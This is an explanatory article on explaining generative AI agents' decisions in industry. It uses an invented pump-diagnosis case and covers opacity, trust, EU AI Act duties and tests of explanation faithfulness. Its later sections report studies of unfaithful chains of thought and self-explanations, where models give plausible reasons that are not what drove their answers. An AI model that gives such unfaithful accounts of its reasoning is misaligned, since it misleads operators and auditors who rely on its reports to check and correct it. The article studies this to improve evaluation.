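# Explaining the decisions of generative AI in industry

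## How generative AI agents make decisions in industry

Generative AI is software that learns the patterns of existing text, images or code and produces new material of the same kind. Factories, chemical plants, power grids and other industrial operations have begun to use it to diagnose faults and recommend how staff should respond. Explaining one of these decisions means telling the people responsible for it which data the system was given and how those data affected the result.

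*Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) describes a traditional automation system as one that follows rules fixed in advance and cannot adapt to conditions outside them. Anyone who wants to know why such a system closed a valve can, at least in principle, look up the rule. When a fault falls outside the predefined logic, plant operators read the alarms, procedures, piping diagrams and process trends to work out how to reach a safe state without triggering a shutdown, according to *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026). Generative AI is now beginning to take on this work, where there is no rule to look up.

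### From a language model to a pipeline of agents

A language model is a neural network that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue whatever text it receives. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out what happens at each step. The network converts the text so far into a list of numbers, the vector $h$. For every token $i$ in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them, it also has a learned vector $w_i$ that stays the same from one request to the next. The product of the two is that token's score, $z_i = w_i \cdot h$, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

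$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The software then selects a token, often by a random draw in which more likely tokens come up more often, adds it to the text and starts again. A diagnosis such as "bearing wear" takes a few of these steps, and there is no written rule about bearings for an engineer to read. The model's possible outputs are also too numerous to list in advance. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ possible continuations of only 20 tokens.

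A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the steps can change the answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether the steps are the reasons behind the answer, even though they read much like an engineer thinking aloud.

On its own, a language model has little information about a particular plant. Retrieval supplies more by searching manuals, maintenance records and notes for relevant passages and copying them into the model's input. *FactoryLLM* (2026), an open-source test bed for smart factories, uses retrieval because keyword search works poorly when an operator's wording differs from the manual's. If the search misses a document, that document cannot influence the answer, and the answer may not show that anything is missing.

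A model can also make a tool call by writing structured text that names a program and its inputs, for example to get the last 24 hours of readings from one vibration sensor. The surrounding software runs the program and adds the result to the model's input.

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeating a loop many times. In Hydari and Iqbal's account, each round starts from a state, which is everything available to the system at that moment, including the goal, the conversation so far, any retrieved documents and the condition of the outside world. The model generates a text from this state, the software reads an action out of the text and carries it out, and the result goes into the state for the next round. The model uses random draws to generate text, and the loop can magnify their effects. One different token may lead to a different search, which returns different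 documents and changes the rest of the run. Fixing the random draws makes a model call repeatable, provided that the model, its input and the numerical environment also stay the same, but readings from a live sensor can still change between runs. An engineer who wants to know why an agent made a past decision therefore cannot rely on a rerun to reproduce it.

In a multi-agent pipeline, several agents with different roles pass work and messages to one another. *CausalPulse* (Shyalika, Jaimini and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Bosch is deploying on a production line. One agent cleans the data and another looks for anomalies. A causal-discovery agent then builds a graph of which process variables can affect which, following rules that plant experts supply, and a root-cause agent ranks the likely causes. On data from the grinding of oxygen sensors, the whole run took about 53 seconds.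 A fairly small language model plans which agents to run and revises the plan after each step, while conventional algorithms do most of the analysis. An engineer can therefore inspect the scores and graph behind the choice of a cause, whereas the choice to run or skip a step comes from the language model.

The evaluation of this system also shows that a success rate can mislead, because software can carry out its steps correctly and still name the wrong cause. Shyalika and colleagues report a success rate of 98.73% on the grinding data, but this rate measures whether the software planned the expected steps, called the right tools, reused earlier results and coordinated its agents properly. When they compared the root-cause rankings with causes they had annotated by hand, the top-ranked cause was correct in 44% of anomalies, and a correct cause appeared in the top three in 73%.

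A job may not need several agents. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a coordinated group at analysing failed overnight tests at the network-equipment maker Westermo. Over 120 runs on two real failures, the single agent produced its reports faster and at lower cost. Two failures are too few to show whether a group would be worth the extra time and cost on harder cases.

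### The pump that vibrates

The following case is invented. Pump P-101 in a process plant begins to vibrate, and a pipeline of four agents deals with it:

1. The monitoring agent notices the vibration and raises an alert.
2. The retrieval agent gathers documents for the others. They include a shift note that reads "probably the bearing again". They do not include the reading of the suction pressure, the pressure at the pump's inlet.
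3. The diagnosis agent works from this material and names bearing wear.
4. The planning agent recommends stopping the pump within 12 hours.

The real cause is cavitation, so a new bearing will not fix the problem. The pressure at the inlet has fallen so low that the liquid forms vapour bubbles, which collapse inside the pump and shake it. The suction-pressure reading would have shown this.

The recommendation looks reasonable to the operator, because worn bearings do make pumps vibrate and the shift note suggests that this pump has had the trouble before. If the operator asks why, the system can correctly answer that the vibration is consistent with bearing wear. But the operator cannot tell from this answer whether the diagnosis came from the vibration data or the shift note, or that a reading is missing.

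A good answer depends on who is asking. The operator must decide whether to stop the pump, perhaps while other alarms are sounding, and needs to know how far to rely on the advice and what could quickly show it to be wrong. It would be enough to say "The diagnosis is based on the vibration and a shift note, and did not use the suction pressure", because the operator can then check the gauge. Without a usable answer, the operator has little basis for trusting the system or overruling it.

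The engineer who maintains the pipeline reviews the case later, with more time, and wants to prevent the same error from happening again. The useful questions at this stage are causal, such as whether the diagnosis agent would have named cavitation if it had received the pressure reading, and whether it would still have named the bearing without the note. If adding the reading is enough to change the diagnosis, the engineer repairs the retrieval agent. If the diagnosis agent follows the note even when it has the reading, better retrieval will not help much.

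An auditor, perhaps working months later, needs to know which documents reached which agent and in what order, what the planning agent recommended, and who approved it. This requires the execution trace, which is the log of messages, tool calls and results from the run itself. An explanation the model generates afterwards is of little use here, however sensible it sounds.

Each weakness in the invented case has some counterpart in published work. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) evaluated language-model agents as the controllers of a modular factory and found that a fault diagnosis became diluted as it passed from one agent to the next. Missing data also caused errors in a version with a single agent, where there was no handover. Without the factory's real-time state, that agent solved 88% of the challenges instead of 93%, because it had trouble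 telling real defects from its own wrong guesses about the state. The drop is modest, but it affects fault diagnosis, which is also the task in the pump example. Nguyen and Truong (2026) describe a risk similar to giving a stray remark too much weight. In *Agentic4PDM*, they warn that agents left free to interpret signals from bearings and motors may overstate weak or conflicting results, and they propose a separate controller that governs how the agents may use evidence.

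### How far industry has got

The best overview of the field is *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, a systematic review by Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026). A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks; language models are the main kind. The reviewers searched four databases in September 2025, found 2,341 distinct publications and kept 88. Each describes a concrete application or case study in which a foundation model takes part in decisions and does more than generate text. Nearly all date from 2024 or 2025.

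To judge maturity, Henkel and colleagues used technology readiness levels, a nine-point scale that runs from basic principles to routine operation.

| Readiness level | What it means | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Basic principles to proof of concept | 14 (15.9%) |
| 4–6 | Laboratory validation to demonstration | 66 (75.0%) |
| 7–9 | System prototype to operational use | 8 (9.1%) |

The 9.1% is a share of publications, not of factories. Henkel and colleagues point out that companies often have reasons to keep working systems confidential, so the top band probably undercounts them. The bottom band is probably an undercount too, because the review excluded purely conceptual work. Allowing for both, the technology seems to reach the demonstration stage quickly and then tends to stay there. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later survey, is broadly consistent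 with this, still describing industrial applications in October 2026 as early and often dependent on predefined workflows.

The change in what agents are for matters more to the question of explanation. Henkel and colleagues compared their 88 publications with an earlier review of 145 on conventional software agents and related systems. Assisting users accounted for 30.9% of the purposes they recorded but did not appear in the earlier review. A publication can count only once for each purpose, so about four in five of the new systems assist users. Planning fell from 35.6% of purposes to 6.5%, and scheduling from 15.3% to 4.8%. Fault diagnosis changed less, from 13.6% to 10.4%. The two collections differ in scope, so the exact differences are uncertain, but sampling is unlikely to explain a rise from zero to nearly a third. Older agents mostly divided production work among machines, while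 the new ones advise a person, who has to decide whether to follow the advice.

Some of these assistants are in daily use. *Rockwell Automation pairs AI with decades of shop floor know-how* (Lim, 2026), a feature on Microsoft's website, describes an assistant used by technicians at Rockwell's Singapore plant. It draws on machine manuals, production data and the knowledge of experienced colleagues. One technician used to leaf through hundreds of pages to find an error code and its recommended fix. Rockwell Automation (2026) reports more than 50 digital and AI-enabled solutions at the site but does not count generative AI separately.

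Hitachi has published more detail about its system, a fault-diagnosis agent that has been on trial at a factory of the air-conditioner maker Daikin since April 2025. *Industrial AI Agents Beyond RAG* (Yoshimura and Nonaka, 2026), by two Hitachi researchers, reports that a joint check with Mitsubishi Chemical followed in December 2025 and a commercial release in February 2026. The first version relied on retrieval from past records and coped with faults that were already in them. On a similar fault, it could detect a clog but not locate it, and on a new one it estimated the wrong cause. This is a serious limit in a factory. The science writer Moriyama explains in a sponsored article about the project that engineers build the equipment not to break, and the failures that do occur tend to lack close precedents.

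Hitachi gave the model the structure of the equipment. People turn the piping and electrical drawings into a graph of how the parts connect. The model then follows a fixed method of accident analysis, in which it assembles the information, models how the parts control one another, examines the components involved in the loss and proposes actions. In one case, a weighing cylinder had taken in 530 grams of refrigerant instead of 500. A general-purpose model with only the work records identified "the valve" as the cause, without specifying which one. With the drawings and the method, the same model identified two solenoid valves and one automatic valve by their part numbers.

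Yoshimura and Nonaka report 90% recall, against 67% for the baseline, with an answer in under 10 seconds. Recall is the share of the experts' answers that appear somewhere in the system's output, so a list with the right valve and two wrong ones would get full marks, even though a worker would still have three valves to check. Hitachi (2025) was already advertising accuracy above 90% when it announced the start of the trial, so the figure cannot be the result of a year of factory use. Daikin's maintenance staff judged the agent as good as an average technician and clearly better than a novice, which is perhaps better evidence of its practical worth.

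Every cause in Hitachi's output comes with a stated reason. For the solenoid valves, the reason is that cylinder 2 may overfill if they do not work correctly. This is useful because a maintenance worker can check it against the drawing, but it explains only how faulty valves would produce the symptom, not why the model chose those valves. The recall figure counts correct causes and does not test the stated reasons.

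## Opacity and why it undermines trust

A system is opaque to a person who cannot find out how its inputs led to its output. The same system may be clear to one person and opaque to another, and the reasons it is opaque can differ from person to person. When the operator of pump P-101 reads "stop the pump within 12 hours", at least four separate obstacles can keep the operator from finding out the reason for that advice, and removing one leaves the others in place.

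### Four sources of opacity

Three of the four forms of opacity come from Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), a paper on machine-learning systems such as spam filters.

One cause of opacity is secrecy. A company may not disclose how its system works, either to protect its business or to stop people from gaming the system. Customers of a closed language model send text to the vendor's computers and get text back, but cannot inspect the model itself. Several vendors also show only a summary of the chain of thought, so an engineer cannot read everything the model wrote before it gave a diagnosis such as bearing wear. Disclosure to the public, or to an auditor bound to confidentiality, would remove this obstacle. A plant can also run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines and keep the whole chain of thought.

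Burrell's next source of opacity is technical illiteracy, the reader's lack of expertise. Reading code or a model's internals is a specialist skill that a pump operator has no particular reason to have. Training would help, as would explanations written for operators, but such explanations seem to be rare. According to *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the European research project EXPLAIN, most explanations suit technical experts and give operators little insight.

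Even with full disclosure, the scale of a language model's computation would make it hard for an expert to understand. Burrell describes a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and the way people reason. An engineer with complete access to the model can read every number in the vector $h$ from which it scores tokens, but there are typically thousands of them and none has a label such as "bearing" or "shift note". Repeating the arithmetic would produce the same token without explaining it. A model small enough to follow would remove this obstacle, but the examples in the EXPLAIN guidebook, decision trees and linear regression, cannot process free text such as a shift note. The Bosch pipeline described earlier partly avoids the obstacle by using conventional algorithms for most of its analysis. Another approach is to keep the large model and develop tools that translate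 its internal numbers into something readable.

Multi-agent pipelines add a source of opacity that is not on Burrell's list, because they spread a decision over several agents. In the pump case, the diagnosis agent had no information that the suction pressure was missing, and the planning agent had none about how the diagnosis was reached. Even if each agent could be understood perfectly on its own, the explanation of the error would lie in what passed between them. A complete execution trace would remove most of this obstacle. Of the four sources, this is probably the easiest to address, because it requires logging but no new research.

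### From opacity to distrust

Trust here means an operator's willingness to rely on advice that might be wrong when a mistake would have serious consequences. Trust is calibrated when its strength matches how often the advice is right. If a system's recommendations are good nine times in ten and an operator expects that, the operator's trust is calibrated on average, even if they have no idea which recommendations are bad. Trust is calibrated case by case when the operator trusts the system less in the cases where it is more likely to be wrong.

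The argument that opacity undermines trust runs as follows:

1. The operator answers for the outcome, whether the operator follows the advice or ignores it.
2. The operator must therefore tell good advice from bad in the case at hand.
3. The system's average accuracy does not show which cases are the bad ones.
4. The operator cannot inspect the system's reasons, which might have shown it.
5. So the operator either withholds trust and loses the good advice, or trusts blindly and accepts the bad advice as well.

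The argument's conclusion follows only if operators have no other way to tell good advice from bad, and often they do. The operator of P-101 can walk over and read the suction gauge, and a low reading would cast doubt on the diagnosis of bearing wear whatever the model's reasons were. The argument therefore applies fully only where an independent check is slow, expensive or dangerous, or where the operator does not know which check to make. It applies to the P-101 operator for the last reason, because nothing in the recommendation suggests checking the gauge.

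Blind trust can also be the sensible policy. Let $p$ be the share of recommendations that are right, $C_w$ the cost of following a wrong one and $C_r$ the cost of ignoring a right one. Always following the advice costs $(1-p)\,C_w$ per case on average, and always ignoring it costs $p\,C_r$. An operator who cannot tell the cases apart does better to follow the advice whenever

$$p > \frac{C_w}{C_w + C_r}$$

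Suppose that 90% of the advice is right, and that the plant loses 20 units when the operator follows wrong advice and 5 when the operator ignores right advice. The threshold for following the advice is then 80% accuracy, so the operator should follow all of it, for an average loss of 2 units per case instead of the 4.5 lost by ignoring it all. If the operator could also spot half of the wrong recommendations without rejecting any right ones, the average loss would fall to 1 unit. Opacity therefore accounts for a loss of 1 unit per case in this invented example, which is not a reason to switch the system off.

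### Relying on a proven record

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, objects that people rely on many things they do not understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they prescribe lithium for mood disorders although its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence that the drugs worked justified their use. London argues that medical AI should meet the same standard, shown by careful tests of accuracy on a well-defined task, and that requiring explanations may deprive patients of a more accurate system.

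London also points out that medical theories about causes have often been wrong, so a convincing mechanism can be weaker evidence than a good trial. In the pump case, an operator who accepts the diagnosis because the mechanism makes sense will order the wrong repair.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that accuracy alone does not help a patient. Clinicians have to use the system and interpret its output, and they may prefer a system they can understand to a more accurate black box. The same could be true of industrial operators. But the argument largely takes this preference for granted, and it may be mistaken.

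A more specific reply is that a language-model agent cannot easily build a proven record. An aspirin tablet is much the same from one year to the next. A generative system differs in three ways, which are not equally important. It can vary between runs, change when its vendor updates it and meet faults that nobody tested it on.

Variation between runs is the weakest reason to distrust an AI agent. Patients also respond differently to the same drug, and trials deal with this by counting outcomes over many patients. Engineers can likewise run an agent many times on each test fault and report how often it is right, which makes the test longer but still gives a meaningful result.

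Updates are a bigger problem, because a model's track record applies only to the version that produced it. A plant can mostly manage this through its own procedures, by keeping the same version of the model, its instructions and its document collection, and repeating the tests before changing any of them. If the model is closed, the plant needs the vendor's cooperation to do this, so secrecy matters even to people who have no interest in explanations.

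New faults are much harder to diagnose. The first version of Hitachi's agent did well only on faults already in its records, so its results on those would have misled an operator facing a new one. Factories also have too few serious failures to build a long record. An agent with an error rate of 14% would still diagnose 20 faults in a row correctly about 5% of the time, since $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. By the usual 95% standard, a record of 20 correct diagnoses therefore cannot rule out an error rate that high. This calculation also assumes that the next fault resembles the previous 20.

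The record must also measure the right thing. The success rate of Bosch's pipeline counts completed steps rather than correctly identified causes, so a manager who treated it as the pipeline's track record would trust the diagnoses far too much.

London's objection therefore succeeds against the general claim that nobody should trust an opaque system. A plant manager can reasonably adopt an agent for common, well-tested faults based on its results. The objection is much weaker when an operator faces a rare fault and cannot quickly check the advice. Even with lithium's record, doctors measure its level in the patient's blood because the effective dose is close to the toxic one. The operator may most need a warning that the fault is unlike anything in the tests, which a system could give without revealing its reasons.

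### Whether opacity holds back adoption

Opacity should slow adoption if operators and managers don't trust opaque systems. There is less evidence that it does than one would expect from how often writers on industrial AI say so.

In a commonly cited 2024 McKinsey survey, 40% of respondents named explainability as a key risk of adopting generative AI, and 17% said they were working to mitigate it. The survey is now old for such a fast-moving field, covered business in general, and recorded what respondents worried about rather than what they did. The gap between the two figures could mean that the worry kept companies from adopting the technology, or that they adopted it without solving the problem.

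In the EXPLAIN Project, 15 partners from Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden worked on eight industrial use cases between May 2022 and April 2025. The project's guidebook says that operators may hesitate to rely on systems they cannot understand and that this lack of trust hinders adoption. However, it presents this as the reason for the project, and its list of key findings includes no measurement of adoption.

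Developers distinguish a model from the tool that explains it, but operators often do not. They may therefore distrust a good model because its explanation is poor, or trust a bad one because its explanation is polished. The project recommends evaluating the model and the explanation tool separately. It also found that trust depends on whether people can control the system and whether it stays useful in their daily work. A better explanation would therefore do little to build trust in an assistant that operators cannot overrule or have no use for.

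The guidebook's market review points to a different conclusion from its introduction. It describes the industrial analytics products TrendMiner and Seeq as strong on ease of use, with little emphasis on explaining models. Plants do buy such products, so a lack of explanations evidently does not rule out adoption, at least for tools that leave the decision to an engineer.

More recent work still treats the link as a hypothesis. SEISMEC's *Why trust in Workplace AI cannot be built on performance alone* (2026) presents a framework by O'Neill, Jarvis and Brown of University College Cork, in which fairness, trust and understanding together influence whether workers accept AI. The researchers have not yet tested these relationships. Opacity could explain why industrial agents tend to stay at the demonstration stage, but high integration costs, poor accuracy or slow safety approval could explain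 it equally well.

Adoption figures could confirm only half of the argument, because opacity can also lead people to trust blindly, which raises adoption. A plant where operators approve every recommendation within seconds would look like a success in an adoption survey.

### What European law requires

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to systems that it classes as high-risk. An industrial system can fall into this class in two ways. It can have a use listed in Annex III, such as serving as a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It also generally counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by a product-safety law listed in Annex I and requires third-party assessment.

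Whether the Act's high-risk rules apply to an industrial system can depend on whether it is a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. A component fulfils a safety function if it is intended to prevent or mitigate such risks. According to the regulation's preamble, systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, performance optimisation or automation do not fulfil one. Since most of the newer industrial agents assist users, many may fall outside the high-risk rules unless their failure would be dangerous.

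The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, which accompany draft guidelines, show that similar systems can be classified differently. An AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network is high-risk, but a tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline is not, because the existing safety systems work independently of it. For electricity grids, anomaly detection that supports decisions about grid stability or shutdown is high-risk, while a system that warns the control centre of an impending outage is exempt because it is one precaution among several. The agents that diagnose P-101 would probably be exempt too, as a maintenance aid, but they might not be if the pump supplied drinking water and the plant relied on them to monitor its pressure.

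Four articles of the Act are relevant to explanation. Under the Act, a provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it.

| Article | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12, record-keeping | The system can log events automatically over its lifetime | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 13, transparency | Deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately | Same dates |
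| 14, human oversight | The people in charge can interpret, disregard, override and stop the system | Same dates |
| 86, right to explanation | People affected by certain decisions can obtain an explanation from the deployer | 2 August 2026, with a complication described below |

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but legislators postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

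Article 12 requires logs that help identify risks and monitor the system in operation. It lists the minimum contents of a log only for remote biometric identification. An auditor of the pump case would need the documents an agent retrieved and the messages between agents, but Article 12 does not specify whether a plant's log must include them.

Article 13 does not require a system to explain its outputs. The instructions for use must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its outputs, but only "where applicable". They must also state the accuracy that deployers can expect and the known circumstances that could reduce it. London would favour this second requirement because it concerns the system's record of performance.

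Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts the duty mainly on providers and so deals poorly with causes that lie in a system's design and in the setting where people use it. An operator responding to six alarms may know about automation bias and still have no time to question the system's advice. Articles 13 and 14 also set no test of whether an explanation correctly identifies what led to an output.

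Article 86 is the only one of the four that gives anyone a right to an explanation. It covers decisions based on the high-risk systems in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure (point 2). It also excludes systems that are high-risk only through Annex I. The right belongs to a person whom the decision significantly affects, for instance in their health or legal position, and not to the operator who has to approve it. The right could still apply in a factory, because Annex III also covers some systems that manage workers, such as those that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour.

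The amended Article 113, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, postpones the rules that define high-risk systems but not Article 86, which grants the right to an explanation. That right therefore seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, although the high-risk classification it depends on will not apply until December 2027.

The 2026 amendments took machinery out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery regulation, including ones on logs, transparency and oversight. These must apply by 2 August 2028.

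Older systems get a further exemption. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The preamble to the 2026 regulation does not specify whether replacing the underlying language model counts as such a change. This omission is awkward for products whose vendors may replace the model several times a year.

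Article 4 already applies to the pump's owner, whatever the risk class. It requires every provider and deployer to take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with these systems. This addresses the lack of expertise that Burrell described, but only weakly, because the 2026 amendments state that nobody has to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

### What safety standards ask for

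Engineers had rules for safety-related software long before the AI Act. The general standard, IEC 61508, covers functional safety, the part of a plant's safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. It grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4 by how much they must reduce risk. Its 2010 edition lists fault correction by artificial intelligence as "not recommended" at levels 2, 3 and 4.

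ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, gives guidance on functional safety and AI but imposes no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify, and no known set of methods is sufficient for Class III. The report treats the degree of transparency and explainability as one of the properties that affect risk. A large language model used for a safety function would probably belong in Class III, mainly because of the scale of its computation.

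One measure it describes is a supervision function that keeps the AI component within safe limits. If a simpler device can block dangerous proposals, nobody has to understand why the component made them. Many plants already have such devices. A conventional vibration trip on P-101 would shut the pump down at a fixed limit, whatever the agents had recommended. This would protect people near the pump, but it would not stop the maintenance crew from replacing the wrong part.

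## Faithful and plausible explanations

The usual definition of a faithful explanation comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper on language-processing systems by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing.

Whether an explanation is faithful or plausible does not show whether the decision was correct. Maintenance staff can check a diagnosis of a worn bearing by opening the pump, and they can judge whether the explanation is plausible by reading it. Checking whether it is faithful requires experiments on the model.

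### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Suppose the diagnosis agent for pump P-101 named bearing wear mainly because of the shift note, and explained: "Bearing wear, based mostly on a colleague's note." The diagnosis is wrong, because the pump is cavitating. The explanation is faithful but not very convincing, which helps the operator, who can see that the diagnosis is based on a guess.

In a second version of the case, the retrieval agent does supply the low suction pressure, and the shift note reads "probably cavitation again". The diagnosis agent names cavitation and explains that the inlet pressure has fallen and vapour bubbles are collapsing inside the pump. The diagnosis is right, and a pump engineer would accept the reasoning. But if the agent was only following the note, and would have named cavitation even with a normal pressure reading, the explanation is unfaithful. This does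 no harm here, but it will on a later shift when the note is wrong and the agent supports it with an equally plausible explanation.

Real models produce every combination. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) analyses 1,303 chains of thought that four fairly old models wrote while answering test questions. Human annotators had labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful.

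| | Faithful reasoning | Unfaithful reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 682 | 107 |
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 |

Unfaithful reasoning was much more common behind wrong answers (45%) than behind right ones (14%), but readers cannot safely infer faithfulness from correctness, or correctness from faithfulness. About 29% of the faithful chains ended in a wrong answer, and 31% of the unfaithful ones ended in a right answer.

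Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. People who rate an explanation, or compare it with one that an expert wrote, are measuring plausibility. Asking maintenance staff whether an industrial assistant's reasons make sense is therefore the easiest way to evaluate it, but it cannot show whether those reasons are faithful. The staff's answers are still useful, but they reflect the staff's expectations as much as the system.

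### Removing the evidence

The most common tests of faithfulness take evidence away and record what happens to the output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations that cite parts of a text, defined two such tests. Let $x$ be the whole input, $r$ the part that the explanation cites, and $p(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives to its answer $y$. Then

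$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \text{ without } r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid r \text{ alone})$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence in its output drops without the part of the input that the explanation cites, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is how much it drops with only that part, so a low value is good, although the name suggests the opposite.

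For the pump, take two items of evidence, the shift note and the vibration spectrum, which shows how strong the vibration is at each frequency. The agent's instructions and the original alert stay in place throughout. The probabilities are invented:

| Evidence the agent receives | Probability of "bearing" |
|---|---|
| Neither item | 0.20 |
| Vibration spectrum only | 0.40 |
| Shift note only | 0.70 |
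| Both | 0.80 |

An explanation that cites the spectrum has a comprehensiveness of 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 and a sufficiency of 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. For one that cites the note, the values are 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 and 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. The explanation that cites the note is more faithful, because the agent's confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.40 without the note but only to 0.70 without the spectrum. An operator would probably prefer the explanation that cites the spectrum, since a spectrum looks more like evidence than a note does. Neither score depends on what is wrong with the pump, so both would be the same if the bearing really were worn.

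The agreement between the two tests means little here because there are only two items. Removing one is the same as keeping the other, so the comprehensiveness of one explanation is always the sufficiency of its rival. An explanation that cites both items scores better still, with a comprehensiveness of 0.60 and a sufficiency of 0. Explanations that cite everything will tend to score best, however little the reader learns from them. DeYoung and colleagues therefore fix the number of words an explanation may cite, for instance at the average number that people highlighted for the same task.

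Overlapping evidence causes a different problem. If either item alone were enough to bring the probability to 0.80, removing just one would change nothing, so each would have a comprehensiveness of 0. Both items would still matter, since each would also have perfect sufficiency. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume that the parts of an input contribute independently. One response is to use Shapley values, which average an item's effect over all combinations of the others.

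An engineer can run these tests on a closed model whose vendor does not reveal probabilities by repeating each condition many times and counting the diagnoses. With 100 runs per condition, the difference between 0.80 and 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.06. The engineer could not be sure from this that the spectrum had any effect, but the effect of the note would be unmistakable.

*ERASER* (DeYoung et al.) shows on real data that a more plausible explanation can be less faithful. It compares two ways of finding the words that drove a classifier's decisions on film reviews. One uses attention weights, numbers inside the network that set how strongly it draws on each word. The other, LIME, varies the input many times and fits a simple model to the results. The attention weights agreed better with the words that people had highlighted, scoring 0.417, where 1 is perfect agreement. LIME scored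 0.280, barely above the 0.259 reached by giving words random scores. But LIME had the higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129), which means the words it found mattered more to the classifier.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) questions whether removal tests work for large language models at all. A model may still call a review positive after every word of praise is removed, because it falls back on what it learned in training. This objection seems weak, since the test has then correctly shown that the model did not need those words, as the paper partly concedes. The stronger objection is that small changes in wording or punctuation can alter a language model's answer, so a drop after removing the note may come from the disturbance rather than the lost content. A sensible precaution is to repeat the test with an irrelevant passage of the same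 length and count only the difference between the two drops.

### Predicting what the model will do

Removal tests suit explanations that point to a piece of the input. Many explanations from language models are a paragraph of prose, and researchers often judge these by their simulatability, the extent to which an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour. If the agent's explanation for P-101 cites the spectrum, an observer will expect the same diagnosis when the note is missing. But without the note, the agent would name the bearing in only 40% of runs. The observer would have expected this change if the explanation had said that the diagnosis came mostly from the note.

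Jacovi and Goldberg accept simulatability as a possible test of faithfulness, but they reject testing it by how well an explanation helps people do their job. The two are easy to confuse. In a simulatability test, the observer has to predict the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong. Whether the observer can correctly diagnose a faulty pump, for example, doesn't affect the score.

The largest recent study, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), tested self-explanations, in which a model explains its own decision. Each of 18 models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answers. Five language models, four of them also among the 18, acted as observers. Given a question and a model's answer, they predicted that model's answer for a case that differed in one or two details. They did this once without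 the explanation and once with it, across 7,000 pairs of cases from seven public datasets.

The explanations helped for every model. Observers' accuracy rose by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Since accuracy was already around 70% without explanations, Mayne and colleagues also divided the gain by the most it could have been:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

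For Claude Opus 4.5, observers' accuracy rose from 74.0% to 81.4%, a gain of 7.4 out of a possible 26 points, or 28%. This normalised gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% across the 18 models, so with the best explanations, observers made about a third fewer errors.

An explanation could help without being faithful. It might describe how a sensible doctor would think about heart disease, which would help if the model's answers resemble a sensible doctor's. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so roughly nine-tenths of it remained. Some of the remaining gain may still reflect faithfulness, because models that learned from similar data may well weigh age and chest pain in similar ways. But only the small part that was lost clearly came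 from information about the particular model that an outsider could not have supplied.

The gain also depends on who is predicting. The two strongest observers gained about 5 points, and the three weaker ones gained 11 or 12. Part of the gain came from correcting the observers' own bias. Without explanations, they expected an answer to change in 17% to 39% of the cases where it stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%.

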